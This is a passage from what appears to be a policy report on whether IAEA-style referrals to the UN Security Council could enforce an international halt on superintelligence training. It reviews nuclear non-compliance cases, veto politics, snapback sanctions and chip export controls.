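These steps resemble the early part of MIRI's proposed path, which begins with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure and continues with secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of major training runs. The two countries would wait until these measures were in place before negotiating limits that each could verify. The incident channel fits this sequence, but neither government has announced any limit on training.

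The United States and China may also lack the staff to negotiate an agreement. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September announcement, argues that besides mistrust, there is the obstacle that neither government has an institution combining the technical ability to test models with authority over national security and experience of diplomacy. A two-country council would need this combination, and it could not borrow inspectors from an international agency as easily as the IAEA's members can.

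Britain is trying a broader route that also bypasses the UN. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that nations must unite behind the principle that humans always retain control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

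According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026), the Manchester Compact that Britain proposes would include independent checks on safety, the reporting of incidents and a role for human intervention. These measures would place conditions on AI development without halting it. There is reason to doubt that they would be enough, because Britain's own AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that those methods would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

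The compact also faces political trouble before negotiations have properly begun. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable. Its headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing", which suggests Britain may have to go ahead with whichever governments agree. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, which ties its own plans to the outcome.

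A G20 declaration would not be legally binding, and the G20 has no inspectors or permanent staff to check whether its members comply. If the United States and China signed the compact, they would accept human control as a shared principle but would still have to create a separate body to verify a halt.

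## Whether reports to the Security Council have led to action

Since 1991 the IAEA's Board of Governors has reported six states to the Security Council: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Only the 2006 report on Iran led to Council sanctions. The Council had already acted against Iraq when the Board reported it. It sanctioned North Korea only after a nuclear test, and it did nothing about Syria. Romania and Libya had already admitted their violations when the Board reported them. In September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, and the Council has not yet agreed on a response.

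Most of the dates and votes up to 2011 in the table come from Findlay. Votes are for, against and abstaining.

| State | Finding of non-compliance | Decision to report | Council's first response | First binding measure | Time from decision to binding measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 18 July 1991 (31–1–3) | Same vote | Condemned the breach, 15 August 1991 | Order to disarm, April 1991 | Council acted first |
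| Romania | 17 June 1992 (no vote) | Same day; letter sent 2 July | None recorded | None | – |
| North Korea | 1 April 1993 (28–2–4) | Same vote; report sent 6 April | Statement, 8 April 1993 | Sanctions, 14 October 2006 | 13 years 6 months |
| North Korea | 12 February 2003 (31–0–2) | Same vote | Call to comply | Sanctions, 14 October 2006 | 3 years 8 months |
| Libya | March 2004 (no recorded vote) | Same resolution | Statement of welcome, 22 April 2004 | None | – |
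| Iran | 24 September 2005 (22–1–12) | 4 February 2006 (27–3–5); report dated 27 February | Statement, 29 March 2006 | Order to suspend enrichment, 31 July 2006; sanctions that December | Almost 6 months |
| Syria | 9 June 2011 (17–6–11) | Same vote | None | None | – |
| Iran | 12 June 2025 (19–3–11) | 9 September 2026 (23–3–8) | Meeting, 27 October 2026 | None so far | – |

Findlay's text dates the Iraq vote to 15 July 1991 and the Iran vote to 5 February 2006. The table uses the dates of the Board resolutions he cites.

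### Iraq, Romania and Libya

Three of these cases are weak evidence of whether a report prompts the Council to act. The Council relied on member states' intelligence when it ordered Iraq to disarm in April 1991, before the IAEA had found a breach. The Board's finding in July drew on inspections that the Council had ordered. All five permanent members sponsored the Board's resolution, and only Iraq voted against it.

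Iraq's case also showed that there is no rule for who decides whether a state has returned to compliance. The Council ended the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq in 2007 without settling this question. In March 2010 the Director General wrote to the Council praising Iraq's cooperation, and that December the Council lifted the last sanctions tied to weapons of mass destruction. A halt agency would need clearer rules for ending penalties, because a government has less reason to correct a breach if it cannot tell what would end them.

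In 1992 Romania's new government discovered that the communist regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. It reported this itself and asked the IAEA to inspect. Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its weapons programmes, after months of talks with Britain and the United States that the IAEA did not know about.

The Board reported both countries only "for information purposes". According to Findlay, Libya sought assurance that no Council member would use the report to justify an attack. Other governments hoped Iran would notice how gently the Board treated a state that cooperated.

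### Why the Board waits

By 2015 the IAEA's staff had reported breaches by eight states to the Board, which had found six of those states in non-compliance. Findlay gives several reasons for the Board's caution. The evidence is seldom overwhelming, and reporting a state to the Council is a serious political step. Some members want to let the accused government explain itself or put things right. The Board also likes to keep control of a case, since the Council is unpredictable and any permanent member can block it.

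The Security Council does not welcome new cases. Its permanent members also sit on the IAEA Board, and Findlay describes the two bodies' moves as "carefully choreographed". The most influential governments have therefore often settled what the Council will do before a report reaches it. If they disagree on the Board, their disagreement continues in the Council.

A state's alliances also affect whether the Board reports it to the Council. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium and, in earlier decades, experimented with separating plutonium. South Korea lobbied hard in Washington against a report to the Council because it did not want to be classed with North Korea and Iran. American officials were divided, but the US ambassador eventually told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting. The Board adopted no resolution. It treated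 Egypt the same way the next year, after inspectors learned of undeclared materials and experiments, some decades old.

There were reasonable grounds for leniency, since the quantities were small and both governments cooperated once the inspectors arrived. But Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the safeguards department at the time, said the decision on South Korea was partly motivated by politics and set an unfortunate precedent. He pointed out that South Korea had refused the agency's requests to visit a laser laboratory in 2002 and 2003.

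Findlay also sees growing politicization in the Board's votes. Support for a finding fell from 31 members over Iraq to 28 over North Korea in 1993, 22 over Iran in 2005 and 17 over Syria. This series leaves out votes that do not fit the decline. The Board's 2003 resolution on North Korea won 31 votes and its 2006 resolution on Iran won 27, and support in the latest Iranian case rose from 19 votes in 2025 to 23 in 2026. The size of the majority seems to depend more on the case and on who holds the elected seats than on the year.

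### North Korea: sanctions after the bomb

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and should have accepted safeguards within 18 months, but it took more than six years. When inspectors analysed the plutonium it had declared, the results did not match its account and indicated at least one earlier, undeclared round of production.

In February 1993 Hans Blix, then Director General of the IAEA, asked to inspect two sites where the agency suspected that North Korea stored nuclear waste. North Korea refused. At a closed meeting, the IAEA's Board of Governors looked at American satellite images of a trench running from the plutonium laboratory to an underground tank. No government had shared intelligence with the Board before. The Board unanimously called for access, and on 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a decision it suspended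 in June.

The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April, with China and Libya voting against. The Security Council issued a mild statement two days after Blix's report reached it, then took another month to agree on a resolution. China objected to demanding compliance, so the resolution only "called upon" North Korea to comply. In November the General Assembly, which had received the same report, voted 140 to one to urge North Korea to cooperate. The inspectors never resolved their original questions.

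In June 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon in a way that frustrated the inspectors' measurements. The Board suspended most technical aid and reported the country again. North Korea quit the IAEA three days later.

Talks between the United States and North Korea ended that crisis. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its main plutonium facilities in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors from the United States and its partners. The IAEA monitored the freeze, which lasted until late 2002. The Security Council imposed no sanctions, but Washington had been seeking them when the talks began, and the possibility of Council action may have helped its negotiators.

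The arrangement broke down after the United States announced in October 2002 that North Korea had acknowledged a uranium enrichment programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. On 12 February the Board found it "further in non-compliance" and reported it to the Security Council again. This time China voted in favour, and only Russia and Cuba abstained.

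The Council still could not agree on what to do. Findlay writes that the Council called on North Korea to remedy the breach, but he also names the country as a case the Council ignored for some years. Six governments, including China, Russia and the United States, began separate talks in August 2003.

On 9 October 2006 North Korea tested a nuclear device. Five days later the Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the treaty. The Council could evidently act within days once its members agreed, but they did not agree on sanctions until after the test, more than three and a half years after the Council received the Board's finding. By then North Korea had the weapon that safeguards were supposed to prevent, and it has not given it up.

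This is the most worrying precedent for a halt agency, because the equivalent of a nuclear test would be a working superintelligence. If the Council waited for that before imposing sanctions, it would be too late to prevent what the treaty was meant to stop.

### Iran from 2003 to 2006: the report that led to sanctions

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. By November 2003 the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, had told the Board that Iran had concealed many of its activities and breached its safeguards agreement. The United States wanted the Board to report Iran to the Security Council immediately, but France, Germany and the United Kingdom preferred to use the possibility of a report as a bargaining tool.

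Negotiations between Iran and the Europeans got some results. In October 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, the process that can turn uranium into reactor fuel or bomb material, and to accept wider inspections under the Additional Protocol. The deal began to break down, and in September 2004 the IAEA's Board announced that it would decide in November whether to take further steps. Just before the November meeting, Iran signed a second agreement with the Europeans, suspending all its enrichment work on condition that they would not support a report to the Security Council.

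That suspension held until August 2005, when Iran's new government resumed converting uranium into the gas used for enrichment. The Europeans then proposed that the Board report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China objected, so the Europeans took the report out of their draft and kept the finding of non-compliance, which gained the Board votes and time. On 24 September the Board adopted the finding by 22 votes to one, with 12 abstentions, and asked Iran to suspend enrichment again.

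In November the Board waited again, this time because Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran in Russia. Iran rejected the offer and in January 2006 began removing the agency's seals from equipment at Natanz. On 4 February the Board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran, with Russia and China in favour.

Iran immediately announced that it would stop applying the Additional Protocol. The threat of a report had helped to secure a pause in enrichment and better inspections. When the IAEA carried out the threat, inspectors lost some of their access before the Council had done anything.

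The Council issued a statement on 29 March, ordered Iran on 31 July to suspend enrichment within a month, and imposed its first sanctions in December. The sanctions came fifteen months after the Board's finding and more than four years after the public revelations.

More sanctions followed, and the Council suspended them under the nuclear deal of 2015, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme. The sanctions gave the negotiators something to trade, which is probably the best result any referral has produced. But the United States and the European Union had also imposed heavy sanctions, so the deal was not due to the Council's sanctions alone.

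### Syria: a finding without a response

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria in September 2007. In April 2008, the United States told the IAEA that the building had been a nuclear reactor under construction. By the time inspectors reached the site that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli bombs.

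Syria refused further visits to the site, and Israel declined to explain why it had suspected a reactor. Some of the agency's staff and several Western governments wanted a special inspection, which would have formally demanded access from Syria. ElBaradei thought the legal basis was too weak. His successor, Yukiya Amano, concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" and that Syria should have declared it.

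On 9 June the Board found Syria in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, with only 17 of 35 members in favour. Russia and China voted against. Russia argued that even if Syria had done something wrong, a site that no longer existed could not threaten international peace.

This argument has some force, because the Council's job is to deal with threats and it has no duty to punish past breaches of safeguards. But the argument leaves out what the inspectors still did not know. They had asked to visit three other places that member states linked to the reactor. If bombing a site removes the Council's reason to act, nobody may ever find out what else the state was hiding.

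Syria's civil war soon became a more urgent matter for the Council and made inspections dangerous. When Findlay published his study in October 2015, the Council had taken no action on the nuclear case, and the Islamic State controlled the area around Dair Alzour. Russia had tried in 2014 to have the Board drop Syria from its agenda, but the governments that had voted for the report defeated the attempt.

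### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The Board found Iran in non-compliance again on 12 June 2025 (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*), mainly because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Nineteen members voted in favour, three voted against (Russia, China and Burkina Faso), and 11 abstained. The resolution did not send the case to the Security Council.

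Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the finding, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States joined the twelve-day war. A campaign of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare, so the finding can hardly have caused it. Still, two governments had used force before the Board decided whether to involve the Council. Grossi addressed the Council on 13 June, according to UN News, but he spoke about the condition of the facilities under attack.

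Later that month, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It cited the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran has since occasionally let inspectors into undamaged plants, but not into the bombed ones. The inspectors therefore lost track of Iran's most sensitive material, its highly enriched uranium, which Grossi had put at more than 400 kilograms shortly before the attacks.

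A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under fire again, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports. The fighting had not ended when the Board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council, on a proposal from the United States, Britain, France and Germany. China, Russia and Niger voted against, and eight members abstained. Another member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to diplomats quoted in the Jamaica Gleaner's *Nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

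Accounts differ on which finding the report is based on. An Associated Press story in The Gleaner cites a June 2025 finding about the uranium traces. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) cites a June 2026 finding about Iran's refusal to open the bombed sites. The Board may have made both. The report came almost 15 months after the June 2025 finding, more than three times the gap between finding and report in 2005 and 2006.

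Iran says that it has not broken its obligations and that American and Israeli attacks have made inspection of the bombed sites "materially impossible". This is a serious point about those sites, since no agency can send staff into a bombardment. But it does not explain the uranium traces, which inspectors had been asking about for years before the first strike, or Iran's failure to provide updated reports on its nuclear material. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 24 September that Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

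The Council has argued about Iran several times since the vote without agreeing on any new measure. UN sanctions had already returned in 2025 through an automatic procedure in the 2015 deal, so members have been arguing over whether to enforce them. On 10 September Russia and China opposed an attempt to revive the Council committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify 2026) described the committee as paralysed on the same day.

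A week later the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate of the experts who monitor the sanctions, according to PressTV's *Russia, China veto US backed anti-Iran resolution at UN Security Council* (2026). PressTV, an Iranian state broadcaster, has a stake in the dispute, but the veto is consistent with the two governments' position at the Board, where they had joined Iran in a statement that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicizing a technical matter.

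On 27 October the Council met to discuss Iran's programme. Grossi urged Iran to grant access immediately, while Russia rejected the legality of the meeting, as PressTV's *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026) reports. The Council heard another briefing on 7 December, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Less than three months have passed since the referral, and in 2006 the Council took almost six to issue a binding order. But Russia and China, which voted for the 2006 report, voted against the one in 2026.

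### What so few cases can show

The permanent members' votes on the Board are a fairly good guide to how the Council responds. All five sponsored the resolution on Iraq and supported the 2006 report on Iran, and the Council used its binding powers in both cases. China opposed the 1993 finding on North Korea, and the Council's response was weak. Russia and China opposed the reports on Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2026, and the Council has adopted no measures in response to either. The 2003 report on North Korea is the exception, since no permanent member voted against it but the Council still failed to agree.

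Six states are too few to separate this explanation from others. Iraq had just lost a war, Syria's reactor had already been destroyed, and Iran in 2026 is fighting two of the governments that accuse it. Several of the reports concern the same country, so they are not independent tests. The strength of the evidence also varied, but it does not explain the results by itself, since the Board had made a firm finding against North Korea years before the Council imposed any measures.

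The list also leaves out cases that governments settled without a referral to the Council. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. He did not accuse either country of a breach, but his report led to political pressure, and both agreed to additional safeguards within about nine months.

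Deterrence is even harder to measure. A government that decides against a secret programme because it fears the Security Council leaves no record of the decision. Most states with safeguards agreements have never been caught in a serious breach, but most of them probably never wanted a bomb, so their good conduct is not evidence that the Council deterred them.

Governments that faced a specific threat of referral provide better evidence. South Korea lobbied its main ally to avoid a referral, Libya sought assurances about the consequences of one, and Iran twice suspended enrichment while the Board was considering one. These governments plainly thought a report would harm their interests. North Korea instead announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty before the Board had reported it.

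Such a threat works only if the government believes the Council might act. Iran had reason to fear this in 2004, when it could not be sure that Russia and China would protect it. It has less reason now that both have used their vetoes on its behalf. A halt agency's referrals would probably carry the most weight against a country that no permanent member protects.

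## Whether the arrangement could bind permanent members and act in time

The IAEA mainly inspects states without nuclear weapons, and the Security Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member. A halt would first have to bind the United States and China, which lead in AI and could each veto any penalty against themselves. Enforcement would also have to stop a violation within days or weeks, but IAEA referrals to the Council have taken months or years to produce a binding order, and some never produced one.

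### Safeguards by voluntary offer

During negotiations over the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose their trade secrets, while American firms would escape both. President Lyndon Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the IAEA. Voluntary-offer agreements with all five nuclear-weapon states came into force between 1978 and 1989.

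Under a voluntary offer agreement, a nuclear-weapon state lists the facilities that the IAEA may inspect, leaving out anything connected with its weapons, and the agency chooses a few of them. The IAEA has a tight budget and little reason to spend it on checking whether a country that already has the bomb is diverting uranium. These agreements were meant to address a complaint about fairness, and nobody expected them to restrain the nuclear powers.

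A halt treaty that let governments choose which sites to list for inspection would fail, because a government could train a prohibited system in a data centre it had left off the list. The If Anyone Builds It draft treaty therefore requires every member to declare, within 120 days, all clusters with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. It has no general exemption for military facilities, but it lets the agency adapt its methods to a site's "sensitivity as relevant to national security". Governments with secret data centres would probably try to widen that clause.

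The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent than the voluntary offers, since it applies the same rules to the permanent members as to everyone else. The United States and Russia destroyed their declared stockpiles under international inspection. But no member has used the convention's procedure for demanding a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, so nobody knows whether a great power would allow one.

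### Why a referral against a permanent member stops at the Council

If a halt agency's board found the United States in breach and reported it to the Security Council, nine members could put the case on the agenda over its objection, because the veto does not apply to procedural decisions. The United States could still block almost everything after the discussion.

The four governments that sponsored the Charter defended the veto in a 1945 statement, reprinted in a United Nations repertory of Council practice. They argued that even an order to investigate might begin a "chain of events" that ended in enforcement, so the veto had to cover investigations too. They also claimed a veto over the preliminary question of whether a decision was procedural. The permanent members had the main responsibility for keeping the peace, the governments said, and "could not be expected" to act on decisions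 they had opposed.

Article 27(3) of the Charter, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain, limits the veto only in narrow circumstances. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014) explains that it covers only substantive decisions under Chapter VI or Article 52(3), which both concern the peaceful settlement of disputes. The Council generally makes recommendations under Chapter VI, so a great power that abstains risks little. The rule does not apply under Chapter VII, so a great power could still veto binding sanctions or military action against itself.

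Even within Chapter VI, the rule is almost never applied now. Only six Council members have abstained because of it, most recently Argentina in June 1960. In 1951 Egypt argued that five members, including Britain, France and the United States, were parties to its dispute with Israel over Suez Canal shipping because they had sent Egypt similar complaints. The five replied that such a broad reading would paralyse the Council, and all voted. The same argument would arise over AI, since every state has an interest in whether anyone builds superintelligence.

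*Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council* (Kato, 2025) connects the rule with Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Reviving the rule would do little for a halt agency, because the Council could then recommend that the United States stop a training run but could not punish a refusal.

Permanent members can also use the veto to protect their allies and partners, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out. Several governments have proposed that permanent members voluntarily give up the veto in cases of genocide or crimes against humanity. The three that use it most, Russia, the United States and China, had not agreed when Lawfare's *Must Russia Abstain on Security Council Votes Regarding the Ukraine Crisis?* discussed the proposals. A similar pledge on AI would also need their agreement.

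### Deadlines in hours and referrals in months

The draft treaty sets much shorter deadlines than the IAEA has worked to. The table compares them with what happened in nuclear cases.

| Step | Limit in the draft treaty | Nuclear experience |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge another member's concern | 36 hours | No general limit |
| Clarify the matter | 5 days | Iran had not explained uranium traces after six years |
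| Open a suspected site | 24 hours | Syria took about two months, then refused further visits |
| Decide whether a state broke the rules | None | About three years after the first visit to Syria |
| Impose a binding penalty | None | Almost eleven months after the Board's decision to report Iran in 2006 |

The 24 hours begin when the agency calls for an inspection, which a majority of its Executive Council must first approve. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The Director-General can tighten the limits on training, cluster size or research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. These changes expire after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves them. If the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, it decides by majority.

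Inspectors could therefore enter a suspected site about a week after a member raised a concern, if the Executive Council voted promptly. But the draft has no deadline for deciding whether a state has broken the treaty or for punishing it. If punishment depended on the Security Council, the case could still take months.

A violator running 100,000 H100 chips at half the draft's rated speed of 990 trillion operations a second would pass the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations in under six hours. The chips could perform about 20 times the limit in the five days allowed for clarification, and about 750 times in the almost six months that the Security Council took to issue its first order to Iran, which carried no penalty.

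Passing the limit would not mean superintelligence was hours away. Scher and colleagues use the same limit, which they set cautiously low, and they estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation. An uninterrupted run of several months is far more worrying, especially if the resulting system could speed up AI research itself.

A violator could also use the delay to hide evidence. The IAEA Board's June 2025 resolution, reprinted in *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), notes that Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad. The items were removed after 2018 and the agency does not know where they went, but inspectors did find uranium particles at the site. An AI model's owner can send a copy abroad over a network, and the copying need not leave any comparable trace at the site.

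Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving chips in use shortens the warning time. If countries dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would instead keep the chips, with inspectors monitoring them, so that people could go on using existing AI. Under the draft treaty, operators must switch off any AI hardware whose use the agency cannot adequately verify.

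Constant monitoring could reveal a violation within hours. It would not stop a government that openly expelled the inspectors and kept its chips running.

### The Baruch Plan's punishment without a veto

The United States tried to overcome both the veto and the shortage of time when it proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. Advisers led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had drawn up a plan for an international authority to own or run the most dangerous nuclear plants, so that any such plant in national hands would be a clear warning. Their plan included no punishments.

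President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, and Baruch insisted on adding penalties. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that a state that seized a plant might build a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared secretly, which would leave little time to discuss a response. "To delay may be to die," he warned, and he said no state should be able to use a veto to protect itself from punishment.

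Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed the penalties, according to a study for the US House of Representatives. The groups apparently thought the penalties were unworkable in the political conditions of the time. Lilienthal acknowledged that the original plan was only a warning device, but he and the others argued that absolute security was impossible. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz also doubted that sanctions would be effective or acceptable.

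The commission adopted a report containing Baruch's clause to remove the veto over sanctions by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The proposed control agency would have reported serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council, much as the IAEA does now. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, accepted majority decisions within the inspection agency but objected that removing the veto over sanctions would violate the Charter.

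A few weeks later, Truman noted in a text published by the Truman Library (1947) that the General Assembly had unanimously supported inspection free of any veto, but that governments still had to resolve the problem of enforcement. They never resolved it, and they also disagreed about international ownership of nuclear plants and about when the United States would give up its bombs. In the summer of 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Council resolution approving the commission's reports. The Assembly endorsed the majority plan that autumn by 40 votes to six, with four abstentions, but its resolution was not binding, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

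The 1957 arrangement ended up close to Gromyko's position on voting. A halt treaty could return to Baruch's idea if the permanent members promised not to veto penalties against violators. Abolishing the veto would require amending the Charter, which any permanent member can block. A promise would be easier to obtain, but a government could break it, and its negative vote would probably still count.

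Time's *Atomic Age*, an article of the period, made a broader criticism of Baruch. It argued that a nation willing to commit a major violation would probably refuse its punishment too, whatever it had promised in a treaty.

### Snapback and the dispute over Iran

Security Council resolution 2231 of July 2015, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran, reversed the effect of the veto. It provided for ending earlier UN sanctions but let any state party to the deal start a procedure, known as snapback, to restore them.

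A state that believed Iran had seriously failed to keep its commitments would notify the Council. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the sanctions returned automatically. Britain, France or the United States could therefore restore them by vetoing that resolution, and Russia and China could not use their own vetoes to stop this.

Britain, France and Germany began the procedure on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes in the 15-member Council, so it would have failed even without a veto. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

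Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the European governments had broken the deal themselves and had not properly followed its procedure for settling disputes. The United States had already damaged confidence in snapback by trying to use it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Almost every other Council member denied that it had the right to do so.

Russia also maintains that resolution 2231 expired on schedule on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's work on Iran's programme ended with it. Russia repeated this position in September 2026, when it and China vetoed the extension of the expert panel that monitors the sanctions, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Eleven members voted for the extension. Snapback had restored the sanctions without Russian or Chinese consent, but extending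 the panel required a new resolution, which they could veto.

The Council could do something similar for a halt agency by adopting sanctions in advance and suspending them while a state obeyed the treaty. A finding by the agency's board, instead of one government's complaint, could reinstate the sanctions. The 30-day period could also be shorter. Under resolution 2231, recommendations on certain nuclear transactions with Iran took effect unless the Council rejected them within five working days.

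Such a procedure could in principle apply even to a permanent member, because the accused state could not veto the return of sanctions that the Council had already approved. But the United States and China would first have to let the Council approve sanctions against them. Iran, by contrast, had no vote on resolution 2231, which also states that the nuclear deal should not set a precedent for any other state.

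### The General Assembly's emergency procedure

When a veto blocks the Security Council, governments can take a case to the General Assembly under the "Uniting for Peace" resolution. The Assembly adopted it in November 1950, after the Soviet Union had obstructed Council action on the Korean War. Arsanjani (2019) discusses the resolution as an expansion of the Assembly's competence.

Any nine Security Council members, or a majority of UN members, can call an emergency session of the General Assembly within 24 hours, and permanent members cannot veto the Council's call for one. The Assembly may recommend collective measures, including armed force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, but it cannot order anyone to carry them out.

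The Assembly has used this procedure against permanent members with different results. In November 1956 it called for a ceasefire in Egypt after Britain and France had vetoed Council resolutions on the Suez crisis. Both withdrew their forces by the end of the year, largely because the United States refused to support the falling pound. In March 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, but Russia kept its forces there.

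An Assembly resolution could help governments that already wanted to act against an AI violator. It could recommend that every state stop selling chips to the violator, and a government that did so could more easily defend the decision at home and to its trading partners. Under the 1957 model, non-compliance reports go to the Assembly as well as the Council, so the Assembly would have the evidence from the start. The resolution's effect would still depend on whether the main chip suppliers followed it.

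### Cutting off the chip supply

A halt agency could also impose penalties without going to the UN. The IAEA's own penalties matter little to a state that no longer wants its help, but every AI developer needs chips. Under the draft treaty, members may sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment only with the agency's authorization. The agency would normally approve chip sales between members. It would examine equipment sales more closely, considering whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. It would normally refuse sales of either chips or equipment to non-members.

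If the Executive Council found a state in violation, it could require that state to give up AI hardware and call on members to impose sanctions. A majority could decide this, and no member could veto it. A medium-sized country that imported all its chips would have good reason to take the threat seriously.

The United States and China would have less reason to comply. Both own large numbers of chips, and an export ban does not stop a training run on chips a country already has. China also makes its own AI chips and has faced American export controls since 2022. The United States depends on factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, but Taiwan relies on American military support, and the Dutch company ASML uses American components. Neither the Taiwanese nor the Dutch government would lightly cut off the United States because an agency told it to.

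Scher and colleagues aim their export controls mainly at states outside the agreement. A stronger penalty would require chips that stop working unless the agency regularly renews their permission to run. The draft lists mechanisms built into chips as one possible means of verification, but the technology for controlling chips remotely is still at an early stage. Scher and colleagues also warn that owners could refuse to update the chips' software. The United States and China would also have to accept that a foreign official could shut down chips in their own data centres.

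### Relying on mutual interest and verification

Supporters of a halt can reply that no institution, inside or outside the UN, can force a great power to obey. A coalition led by the United States and China would face the same problem. If the Security Council could order sanctions against one of them, other governments would still have to cut trade with one of the world's two largest economies. Military action would risk nuclear war. The veto makes this limit explicit, but abolishing it would not let the UN enforce a decision against either country.

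On this view, each country would observe a halt because it wanted the other to do the same, and inspectors would check whether both were complying. The American and Soviet arms treaties worked in roughly this way. Neither country could have an outside body punish the other, but each could complain about suspected cheating and withdraw if that failed, as the United States did from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 over Russian non-compliance.

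American, British and Canadian leaders conceded a similar limit in November 1945, when they declared that no system of safeguards could by itself stop "a nation bent on aggression" from making atomic weapons. Baruch quoted their declaration the following year.

The reply is convincing about coercion, but mutual interest may also be weak. A government would gain nothing by cheating if it expected superintelligence to kill its own people, but Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. They also foresee that leaders might later have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

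Retaliation would also be more dangerous than in nuclear arms control, where a country could respond to a rival's extra missiles by building some too, and a few missiles seldom changed the balance. A country that caught its rival close to superintelligence might restart its own AI programme, which would create a second dangerous project without stopping the first.

The agency should send urgent findings to Washington and Beijing at the same time as it sends them to the Security Council, so that an early warning gives the two governments time to negotiate before either feels it has to race. The 1957 model allows this, since the IAEA's Statute already requires the Board to report non-compliance to all members as well as to the UN.

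## Whether autonomy protects an agency's independence and its secrets

Under the 1957 agreement, no UN organ can order the IAEA to change a finding. Western governments wanted this autonomy partly to keep quarrels over colonial rule and apartheid out of a technical agency. The quarrels arose at the IAEA anyway, because the governments arguing at the UN were also IAEA members.

### Political disputes inside the agency

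At the IAEA's first General Conference in 1957, Soviet-bloc governments objected that the government on Taiwan had no right to represent China. The Western majority kept Taiwan's delegates seated until 1971. The UN General Assembly recognized Beijing that October, and the IAEA's Board did the same on 9 December. The agency's 1957 agreement with the UN required it only to consider the Assembly's resolutions, but few of its members wanted the two organizations to recognize different Chinese governments. Beijing did not join the agency until 1984. Taiwan lost its membership but continued to accept inspections, which limited the dispute's harm to safeguards.

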